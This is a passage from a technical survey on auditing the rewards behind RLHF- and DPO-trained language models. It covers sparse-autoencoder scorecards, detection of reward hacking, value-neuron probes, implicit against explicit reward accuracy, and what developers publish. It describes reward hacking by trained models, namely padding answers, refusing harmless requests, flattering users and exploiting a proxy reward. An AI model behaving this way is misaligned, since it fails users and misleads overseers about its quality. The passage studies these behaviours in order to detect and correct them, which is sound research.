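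They also don't state whether they calculated the correlations within each prompt or over all prompts together. Training never requires the scorer to compare answers to different prompts, so theory predicts agreement only within a prompt. A high correlation over all prompts would need some other explanation.

Two further comparisons would make the test more informative. The first is to check each recovered reward against the other known rewards, a control that the toxicity and helpfulness experiments also lacked. All five reward models should prefer a competent answer to a confused one, so a reward recovered from the UltraRM policy might also correlate well with HelpSteer2. The second is to calculate the exact log ratio, which Beigi and colleagues could have done because they had the weights of both models. If the exact ratio correlated better with the known reward, the difference would be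 due to sampling and the scorer. Otherwise, the remaining error would more likely come from PPO.

The method needed 50,000 pairs of answers to reach its highest Spearman correlation, 0.89. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.84 with 10,000, and using more than 50,000 did not improve it. A scorer with 24 million parameters reached 0.78, while one with 98 million reached 0.89 and a larger one did no better. Using one reference answer per prompt instead of four lowered the correlation only to 0.86 and cut training time by almost three quarters. These tests seem to use UltraRM, which the method recovered best of the five rewards, so rewards that are harder to recover may need more data.

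### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

Beigi and colleagues then trained the reference model again with the recovered reward and compared the result with the original RLHF policy, the target. They also tried two methods that don't recover a reward, imitation learning on the target's answers and DPO with the target's answers as preferred and the reference model's as rejected. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better.

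| Model | KL divergence from the target | Known reward | Comparisons won against the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model, no retraining | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The new policy achieved 94% of the target's gain in known reward, but its divergence from the target fell by only 48%, so part of its gain came from giving different answers from the target's.

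A divergence of 0.024 is about half the starting value of 0.0458, and both are probably averages per token. If 0.0458 applied to whole answers, the two models would be too similar for any judge to pick out the target's answer more than about 65% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred the target's answer in 82% of comparisons. At 0.024 per token, the divergence over a 200-token answer would be 4.8, which would mean the models' behaviour was still far from identical. The paper's appendix also reports the divergence inconsistently, as 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another, for what appears to be the same setup.

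The missing beta doesn't affect rankings, but it matters for retraining. If beta was 0.1, the scorer's gaps are ten times as large as the known reward's. Retraining on the scorer with a KL coefficient of 1 would lead back to the target, but keeping the original 0.1 would make the optimal shift in log-probabilities ten times too large. Beigi and colleagues write that they kept the PPO settings identical and don't mention rescaling the scores. They may have avoided the problem by using a coefficient that adjusts during training, as they did in their later repairs.

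DPO came closer to the target than the recovered reward, so an auditor who only wants to copy a model's behaviour would do better with DPO. The scorer, however, is easier to break down into features because it is a separate network with a simple final layer.

### From one score to a list of features

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate them by rewriting the network's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this method to explicit reward models.

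Beigi and colleagues apply it to the scorer's last layer of activations, *h*. The scorer multiplies *h* by a fixed list of weights *w* and adds a constant. The autoencoder turns *h* into features *f*, keeps only the *k* strongest, and rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from them. They train it to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\,(w^\top h-w^\top\hat h)^2$$

The first term penalises errors anywhere in the activations. The second adds a penalty for errors that would change the score.

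Each feature *i* has a direction *d<sub>i</sub>* in the space of activations. Because the scorer's final step is linear, the score splits into a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i\,f_i(x,y)+c,\qquad \omega_i=w^\top d_i$$

The breakdown shows an auditor how much each feature contributes to an answer's score. A score of 1.6, for example, might consist of 1.2 for addressing the question, 0.5 for restating it, 0.3 for a closing list of caveats, and a constant of −0.4. The constant means little, as in any recovered reward, but the auditor can compare two answers to the same prompt feature by feature.

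The scorecard adds up exactly to the score of the rebuilt activations, so its accuracy depends on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the original activations. Beigi and colleagues report neither the dictionary size nor the reconstruction error. The features also come from the scorer, a network trained afterwards, not from the policy. If the policy often opens its answers with "Certainly" and the scorer uses that to recognise them, the scorer may develop a feature for the word even if RLHF never rewarded it and the opening was a side effect of something else.

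### Finding features linked to reward hacking

To find the suspicious features, an auditor first collects 100 to 500 answers that scored well for bad reasons. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues average its contribution ω<sub>i</sub>*f<sub>i</sub>* over these hacked answers, then compare that average with ordinary answers:

$$H_i=\frac{\text{average on hacked answers}-\text{average on ordinary answers}}{\text{standard deviation on ordinary answers}}$$

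The method flags a feature if it raises the reward of the hacked answers on average and *H<sub>i</sub>* is above 2. Without the comparison, the method would flag features such as helpfulness, which contribute a lot to nearly every good score.

This index works best for features that are rare in ordinary answers. Suppose a feature contributes 1 when present and 0 otherwise. If 1% of ordinary answers have it, the method flags it once about 21% of hacked answers have it. But if 30% of ordinary answers have it, the average on hacked answers would need to exceed 1.2, which is impossible because the feature never exceeds 1. Under this simple assumption, the index can't flag any feature found in more than a fifth of ordinary answers. The limit is less strict for real features, which vary in strength, but the index can still miss a fault that training has made routine, such as needless padding in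 half of a model's answers.

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking. The first was in an artificial setup where the policy optimised an imperfect *proxy* reward, and a second scorer, the *gold reward*, stood in for true quality. The other two were padding and refusing harmless requests. For padding they found 22 features, grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. For refusals they found 19, grouped into stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

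The labelled examples had already pointed to padding or refusal, so the feature names don't show that the method found these patterns without being told what to look for. GPT-4o also named each feature by summarising the passages that activated it most, and all of those passages came from hacked answers. If every passage comes from a padded answer, GPT-4o is likely to find padding. Passages from ordinary answers would show what else activates the feature.

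They then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect other hacked answers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the toxicity experiments.

| Kind of reward hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule for the fault | Flagged features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial proxy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

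The flagged features did best every time, but only they had the benefit of the labelled examples. A simple classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. If it detected hacked answers equally well, the recovered reward would still help explain them, but detection alone wouldn't justify the effort of recovering it.

The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged answers were hacked. None of the paper's tables support this, and an AUROC doesn't determine precision. A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 might catch 80% of hacked answers and wrongly flag 15% of the rest. If half of all answers are hacked, 84% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are hacked, as could easily happen in a deployed model, 22% are correct.

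### Retraining without the flagged features

The scorecard lets a developer change the reward one feature at a time. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into a part from the flagged features and a clean part from the rest, then tried four repairs:

- optimising only the clean part;
- optimising the clean part minus a multiple of the flagged part;
- optimising the clean part while keeping the flagged part below a limit;
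- sampling 16 answers per prompt, choosing the best by the second formula and fine-tuning on those that pass a filter, which needs no reinforcement learning.

Subtracting the flagged part worked best against the artificial proxy. Ordinary PPO reached a gold reward of 3.52, with the proxy reward 1.86 higher. Subtracting the flagged part raised the gold reward to 4.38 and reduced the gap to 0.41. These figures imply that the proxy reward fell from 5.38 to 4.79, so the gap narrowed both because the gold reward rose and because the proxy reward fell. InfoRM, the best of the existing methods tested, left a gap of 1.08.

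The same repair reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. These results are better evidence of what the features represent than the features' names are. If the flagged features had mostly represented legitimate caution, penalising them should have made the model answer more harmful requests.

A control with randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones. Another useful control would penalise the output of a classifier trained on the labelled examples. No independent replication of *IR3* appears to exist yet, and one is especially needed because some of the paper's claims do not fully match its tables.

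### Faults that nobody has labelled

Collecting the 100 to 500 hacked examples takes modest effort when the auditor already suspects a fault. Suppose users complain that a model pads its answers. The auditor can collect padded answers, find the features that contribute unusually strongly to them, and check whether penalising those features fixes the problem.

Suppose the training also rewarded the model for agreeing with users who mention their job title, and nobody has noticed. The auditor has no examples of this behavior and so can't calculate the index. The relevant feature may well be in the dictionary, but the auditor would have to spot it among many others. They could read the features with the largest contributions, though most of these will probably represent ordinary virtues such as answering the question. The method is much better at confirming and locating a known fault than at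 discovering an unknown one, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnosis requires some prior idea of what the hacking looks like.

Automated search could supply some of the missing examples. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. This removes the need for the hand-labelled set, but it requires an explicit reward model, which an outside auditor may not have.

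### Looking for a reward in the policy's activations

An auditor who has the model's weights can also look for traces of the reward inside the policy. Marks and colleagues made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023; an earlier version was titled *Beyond Training Objectives*). They trained Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m to continue film reviews with positive words. The known reward came from VADER, a list of words that people have rated for sentiment from −4 to 4.

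They recovered a value for each word in four steps:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the policy's activations, in the layers that fine-tuning had changed most.
2. Collect matched positive, neutral and negative inputs, and record the features active at the word that sets the tone.
3. Measure the distance between the features for each positive or negative input and those for its neutral partner, and put a minus sign in front of the distance for negative inputs.
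4. Fit a linear model that predicts this signed distance from the activations, apply it to words on the VADER list, and rescale the results to run from −4 to 4.

The recovered values had almost no relation to the known ones. Kendall's tau was 0.04 for Pythia-70m, 0.09 for Pythia-160m and 0.02 for GPT-Neo-125m, and only the Pythia-160m result was statistically significant. For negative words alone, the paper describes two of the three correlations as significant, but the p-values are 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

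In a sample of 30 words from GPT-Neo-125m, the recovered value has the right sign for 28, all except "reluctantly" and "lost", and tau is about 0.5. Tau for the full list was 0.02, so the sample can't be typical of it.

Even a high correlation would have been hard to interpret. The researchers supplied the sign of each distance themselves, so the linear model learned to separate positive from negative sentiment. Language models represent sentiment before any RLHF, because it helps them predict text. In the later version of the study, similar probes classified inputs as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy, but probes on an untuned model might be almost as accurate. Marks and colleagues don't report that comparison. The later version also calls the result "learned feedback patterns", a more cautious term than the earlier "implicit reward model".

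They checked their results by having GPT-4 describe features and judge which ones related to the reward. Setting those features to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m, and left it at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. Without a test that removes the same number of randomly chosen features, it's unclear whether the small drops happened because these features related to the reward.

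The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's descriptions may also be too specific. All the sample text came from film reviews, so a feature for any negative opinion could look like a feature for negative film reviews. In a related experiment, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in the trained model as detecting opinions about films, but it also described 13 of 50 that way in the model before RLHF. GPT-4o's labels in *IR3* could have the same problem.

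### Neurons that predict success

More recent work looks for the model's *value*, the reward it can expect from a given point onwards. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the value of each partial answer, so it makes sense to look for it in the activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) studies this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the value is the chance that the model will get the answer right.

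They trained a small network, a probe, to predict this chance from one layer's activations. The training makes each prediction match the next one and the final prediction match the actual result. They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the activations, which they call value neurons.

Predictions made before the model starts to answer are modestly accurate. Their average AUC across four models and two sets of problems was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for predictions based only on the length of the question. By the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

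One experiment set value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, taking the top 1% in one layer at a time, for four early layers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In a separate test on one layer, accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than 4 points.

This shows that the model's ability to reason well depends on these activations, but not that it depends on them because they represent value. Some activations in language models are unusually large, and zeroing them could disrupt almost any calculation. Factual answers also tend to be short, so errors have less room to build up. Xu and colleagues describe the results as causal evidence in the abstract, but in the main text they call them preliminary and mention the overlap with large activations as a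 possible confound.

They also looked for neurons that predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next, and called these dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain. The experiment also tests the implicit reward. In theory, the log ratio for a step equals any immediate reward plus the change in value, divided by beta, so it should also identify good steps. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates, and the method being tested chose one. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3% with the probe, 66.1% with a random choice, and 63.5% with the log ratio between the trained and base models.

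The log ratio therefore did worse than choosing at random. Xu and colleagues had trained the probe on maths problems with known answers, which gave it an advantage, but this doesn't explain why the log ratio did worse than chance. The theory holds only for an optimal policy, and these models may be far from optimal. The log ratio also tends to grow with each token the policy writes, so it may have favoured long paragraphs. An auditor shouldn't assume that the implicit reward of a single reasoning step measures how much that step helped.

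A probe like this can't discover an unknown reward either, because training it requires the reward. Someone could train a similar probe to predict the length of an answer, and its success wouldn't show that RLHF had rewarded length. Xu and colleagues found that value neurons in two models fine-tuned from the same base overlap more than chance would predict, but the overlap might come from the base model. Running the probe on the base model too would help show whether reinforcement learning created the value neurons or they were already there.

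## Tests on held-out preferences: implicit against explicit reward models

A developer can train an explicit reward model or a DPO policy on the same preference dataset, and either one can score any answer. If the two scores predict preferences on new pairs equally well, an auditor who has only the policy and its reference model has little need for a separate reward model. The explicit reward model is a few points more accurate in most direct comparisons, but the policy's implicit reward does better on some kinds of test.

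### What ranking accuracy measures

The usual measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w)=r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

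Random scores get 50% accuracy, and neither beta nor the unknown constant for each prompt affects the result. Accuracy tests whether a score agrees with the labellers. The implicit reward describes the policy correctly by definition, so accuracy can't test that.

When labellers disagree, even the best possible score is well below 100%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum at 60% to 70% for the older human-preference test sets, so a score of 65% on one of them could be close to the maximum.

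Accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. An explicit reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description and 4.47 to a copy that named the wrong quantum effect. Accuracy counts this pair as correct, although a difference of 0.01 hardly shows that the model can detect the error. A longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66, higher than both.

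Accuracy is also measured only on the answers in the test set. Optimisation pushes a model towards the answers with the highest scores, which may be unlike any in the test set. Bou and colleagues' round-1 reward had this problem. It apparently ordered about three quarters of pairs correctly, but a model trained with it still learned to write useless fragments.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B as both implicit and explicit reward models, separately on each of three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback). They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows their results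 averaged over the nine combinations of model and training dataset.

| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the training dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| From the five other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

On familiar data, the implicit and explicit reward models performed about equally, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of individual comparisons. On unfamiliar data, it did better in over 90%. It was ahead in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Across all their tests on unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model fell short by 3% on average and 7% at most.

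The explicit reward models also lost about 10 points when tested on other datasets, compared with 13 for the implicit rewards. An auditor should therefore worry more about how far the test answers are from the training data than about which kind of reward is available. However, in the per-dataset results for Gemma-2B, the implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit one in 4 of the 15 unfamiliar cases.

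Other datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labellers all at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time with Gemma-2B. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. In another they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two Llama-3-8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both. The second test is closer to an audit, because auditors often want to score answers they wrote themselves or took from another model. The explicit reward model also produced the better policy when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label a model's own answers for further rounds of DPO.

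### Results on public benchmarks

RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, trick questions, safety, code and maths. Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 public models on it, including explicit reward models and chat models trained with DPO. The best explicit reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0, and Tülu 2, a DPO model with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1. On the older human-preference test sets, Tülu 2 was right only 52.8% of the time, while the leading explicit reward models scored over 70%.

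These models had different training data, and some of the explicit reward models had trained on other parts of the same test collections. The leaderboard shows how models publicly available in 2024 performed, but it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Lin and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with Gemma-2B. The explicit reward model scored 69.4 against the implicit reward's 63.8 after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5 against 61.6 after HH-RLHF. After Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, at 60.1 against 56.3.

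The strongest opposing evidence comes from RM-Bench, which covers similar subjects but makes the two answers harder to tell apart. In most pairs GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the worse one contains an error. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown, so each prompt gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared models from the Tülu series trained on the same preference data. The last column shows the results when they left out the reference model and scored answers by the DPO policy's log-probability alone.

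| Preference data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | Policy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward did better than the explicit reward model on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. Lin and colleagues found an average gap of about the same size in favor of the explicit model. So the explicit model isn't always better, and the kind of pair affects which one does better.

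The last column shows how much accuracy an auditor loses without the reference model. Log-probability alone nearly always favours the shorter answer. The answers differ in style in two thirds of RM-Bench's comparisons, and the worse answer is the plainer one in half of those, so a score based on length would get about half of them right. This fits the results, which are all close to 50%.

DPO doesn't prevent a reward from favoring elaborate style. The implicit reward of a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored the better answer higher 86.9% of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, but 37.7% of the time when the worse answer did. One of the best explicit reward models showed the same weakness, with accuracies of 89.0% and 46.6%.

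### Why the two scores learn different things

Razin and colleagues asked why the accuracies differ. Both rewards can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model takes the network's internal state after the whole answer, *h*(*x*, *y*), and multiplies it by a list of weights. The implicit reward depends on each token's probability, which the network computes from its internal state before that token.

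For example, suppose every answer is a single word, and training teaches a model to prefer "yes" to "no". We then ask it to compare "certainly" with "nope", neither of which appeared in training. Assume that training changes only the last layer, so the internal states stay the same.

Training moves the explicit reward model's weights towards the internal state for "yes" and away from the one for "no". If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", the score of "certainly" rises too. In the policy, the last layer has a separate set of weights for each word. Training raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but it doesn't change the weights for "certainly" or "nope". Their probabilities change only because all probabilities must sum to 1, so both change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, and the accuracy is 50% however long training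 continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for any one-token answers that don't appear in the training set.

For longer answers they calculate how one small training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer *y*′ to a prompt *x*′. For the explicit reward model, with the internal states still fixed, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y')=\eta g\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\;h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

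Here η is the learning rate, and *g* is a positive number that is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The angle brackets denote how closely two internal states align. The new answer gains if its state aligns more closely with the preferred answer's state than with the rejected one's, whatever words it uses.

The implicit reward changes through a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term multiplies the alignment of the two internal states just before those tokens by a coefficient:

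$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\text{same token}]-p(\text{new token in the training context})-p(\text{training token in the new context})+\sum_v p(v)\,p'(v)$$

The last term sums over the vocabulary and measures how similar the two next-token distributions are. Terms for the preferred answer count positively and terms for the rejected answer negatively. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other words. If both answers continue with "yes", ρ is about 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34. If the training answer has "yes" and the new one has "certainly", ρ is about −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46. Rewarding "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "certainly", because the two words are alternatives for the same place in the sentence.

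The real training runs changed the whole network, so this calculation is only a guide to them. Razin and colleagues tested its prediction on statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers, then trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, with agreement preferred. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit reward models still ranked all of them correctly, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

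An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and the wording probably explains it. Two of the four disagreeing answers in training began with "My", and none of the agreeing ones did. Both reworded agreeing answers also begin with "My", so a score based on tokens would be lower for them. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but different wording could have produced a very different accuracy.

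### Paraphrase, translation and change of subject

The larger experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each model as both an implicit and an explicit reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the answers in 200 test pairs, and also tested the models on maths and code.

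| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| RewardBench code | 83.0% | 75.4% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording and do as well or better when the subject changes. The table supports the second conclusion. The first needs a caveat, because the implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by 6 to 7 points, while translation lowered the accuracy of the explicit reward model by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit reward by only about 3. The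 explicit reward model still remained the more accurate of the two. Razin and colleagues reply that the original test answers are also new wordings of familiar kinds of content, so the initial gap also comes from the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording.

This gap of 10.6 points is much larger than the average of under 2 points that Lin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. The amount of training data could explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 examples, and a score learned word by word should improve as training covers more words. If so, the 10.6-point gap would overstate the problem for a released model whose developer used a large preference dataset. Training both kinds of reward model on increasing amounts of the same data would test this explanation.

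After training on maths problems, both kinds of reward reached 97% on held-out problems from RewardMATH, the training dataset. On RewardBench's maths pairs, however, the explicit reward models reached 98.8% and the implicit rewards only 51.5%. Each of those pairs compares a human-written reference solution with a model's faulty one, so a reward could separate them by style without checking any maths. The implicit rewards had scored 73.7% on the same pairs after training on general chat, and training on maths is unlikely to have made them worse at recognising correct solutions.

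The implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens may sometimes help it. Lambert and colleagues note that the correct and faulty programs in many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. The internal states after two such programs could be almost identical, leaving an explicit reward model little basis for telling them apart, while the implicit reward includes a separate term for each changed token. This would fit the implicit reward's lead on code, and perhaps its lead on RM-Bench, where some of the errors are just as small. No experiment has tested this explanation, and Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards do better on some unfamiliar subjects.

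They tested two other explanations for the implicit reward's lower accuracy, using Llama-3.1-8B. The implicit reward depends on internal states in the middle of an answer, which may not reflect its full meaning, so they trained an explicit reward model on the average of these states. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model. Neither change removed the gap. The second result doesn't contradict the policy's poor results on RM-Bench without a reference model, because there the developers had trained with one and the testers then left it out.

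### Whether the difficulty lies in generating answers

Another explanation is that a DPO policy must learn both to rank answers and to produce them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model learning both might rank answers less well than one that only learns to rank.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B once as an implicit reward model and once as an explicit one, using 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. When the researchers had the policy generate one route per network, none were valid.

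A policy can rank correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). When δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. So if the reference model generates a valid route once in a billion attempts, the policy can rank routes perfectly and still generate a valid one fewer than three times in a billion.

This result refutes the claim that an implicit reward has to learn to generate good answers before it can recognise them. The implicit reward's lead means little, since it amounts to two or three test pairs. The experiment also used only one artificial task, with test networks much like the training ones, so generation could still cause difficulty in other settings.

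*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to the greater difficulty of generating good answers, the explanation that the Hamiltonian experiment challenges. It adds that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit the data, and that large vocabularies full of rare tokens make learning inefficient. It proposes removing the log-softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into log-probabilities, and reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective.

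Such an improvement wouldn't show which explanation is right. If we remove the softmax from the calculation by Razin and colleagues, the three probability terms disappear from the coefficient ρ, leaving only the "same token" term. Rewarding "yes" would then no longer push down "certainly", so their account also predicts some benefit.

The remedy has a drawback for auditors. The modified reward might predict preferences better, but it would no longer measure how training changed the probability of an answer. Like Li and colleagues' endogenous rewards for single tokens, it would depend on the overall level of the raw scores, which the policy's probabilities don't determine.

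### A paraphrase check

Suppose an auditor finds that a flattering reply has a higher implicit reward than a blunt one, and the difference disappears when the auditor rewords both. The first measurement is still correct, since training did raise the probability of that flattering text relative to the blunt one, and users will see the effect whenever the model uses those words. But the auditor can't conclude that training favoured flattery in general, because it may only have favoured a phrase such as "Great question".

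Checking several wordings of each reply would help to separate the two cases:

1. Write a flattering and a blunt reply to the same prompt, with the same factual content and similar lengths.
2. Produce several paraphrases of each that share as few words as possible with the original. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this for their test answers.
3. Check that the meaning survived. In a hand-checked sample from that experiment, 39 of 40 paraphrases were valid. For this purpose, the auditor also needs to check that the flattering versions still flatter and the blunt ones don't.
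4. Compute the implicit reward of every version, and compare each flattering version with each blunt one.

In the example below, the original replies have the same rewards in both cases, 0.8 and 0.3.

| | Flattering versions | Blunt versions | Comparisons that favour flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 16 of 16 |
| Second case | 0.8, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.0, 0.2, −0.1 | 8 of 16 |

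The first case is evidence of a reward for flattery on this prompt. In the second, the wording caused the original gap of 0.5. The auditor should repeat the check on many prompts, because the 16 comparisons reuse the same eight texts and so are not independent.

Paraphrases that avoid the obvious words can sound unnatural, and the log ratio is least reliable for text that the policy would rarely write. If the auditor can sample from both models, a second test is to count how often each one shows the behaviour. If 10% of the reference model's replies to a set of prompts flatter the user and 30% of the policy's do, preference training made flattery more common, regardless of its wording. This test works only for behaviour common enough to measure, so the auditor has to rely on paraphrases for rare behaviour.

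## Observation of released models: what an outside auditor can inspect

Calculating an implicit reward requires both the policy and the reference model. An outside auditor has only what the developer publishes, so the developer's choice of what to publish often matters more than whether it used RLHF or DPO.

### What disappears with the reward model

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) made an early case for publishing reward models. Outsiders could already try to provoke bad answers from a chat model whose weights were secret, but they couldn't test the reward model behind it. A developer may also reuse a private reward model to train its next chat model, and any undetected fault would carry over. Lambert et al. proposed comparing the scores of harmful and neutral texts, searching for strings with unexpectedly high or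 low scores, and checking that rewording a text doesn't change its score.

These tests need only a network that takes in text and returns a number. If a company's reward model gives flattering replies an extra half point, an auditor can find this before the company trains a policy on it, then check whether the next version has the same fault. Other researchers can repeat the test without access to the policy if the company publishes the reward model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick concluded that removing the reward model would make it harder to see how values are encoded and that auditors would need different methods. They thought removing it might also help, because a shorter training process leaves less room for misspecified rewards and for policies that exploit them.

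DPO leaves a reward that an auditor can test. Anyone with beta and both checkpoints, the trained policy and the reference model, can calculate the implicit reward of any text, so the tests used on explicit reward models also work here. A developer can version and publish the two checkpoints like any other files. However, calculating an implicit reward requires access to the policy itself, whereas a company can publish an explicit reward model and still keep its chat model private.

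An explicit reward model is usually a large neural network with no readable rules, and developers have seldom published the one they used. Many reward models are now public, but an auditor can learn little from them about a particular chat model unless its developer trained with them. Even the reward model used in training shows only what was rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned. An auditor who had both that reward model and the two checkpoints could find the differences by looking for answers on which the explicit and implicit rewards disagree.

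Neither kind of score shows why an answer was rated as it was. If one answer scores 3.1 and another 2.4, the auditor still has to vary their length, tone and content to find out why. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick add that averaging over labellers can hide disagreement. A middling score might mean that everyone found an answer mediocre, or that half of them liked it and half hated it.

So the transparency argument is strong when a developer keeps either DPO checkpoint private, and much weaker when it publishes both.

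### What developers publish

The table compares four kinds of release.

| Release | Public checkpoints | Preference data | Beta | Reward model | What an auditor can recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 (fully open, 2025) | Pretrained, fine-tuned, after DPO, and final | Public | Training code is public | DPO uses none | The exact implicit reward of the DPO stage |
| Gemma 2 (open weights, 2024) | Pretrained and final | Not released | Not released | Not released | A log ratio covering all training after pretraining |
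| Qwen 3 32B (open weights, 2025) | Final only | Not released | Not released | Not released | Log-probabilities under the final model |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT models (closed, 2025) | None | Not released | Not released | Not released | Estimates from the model's answers |

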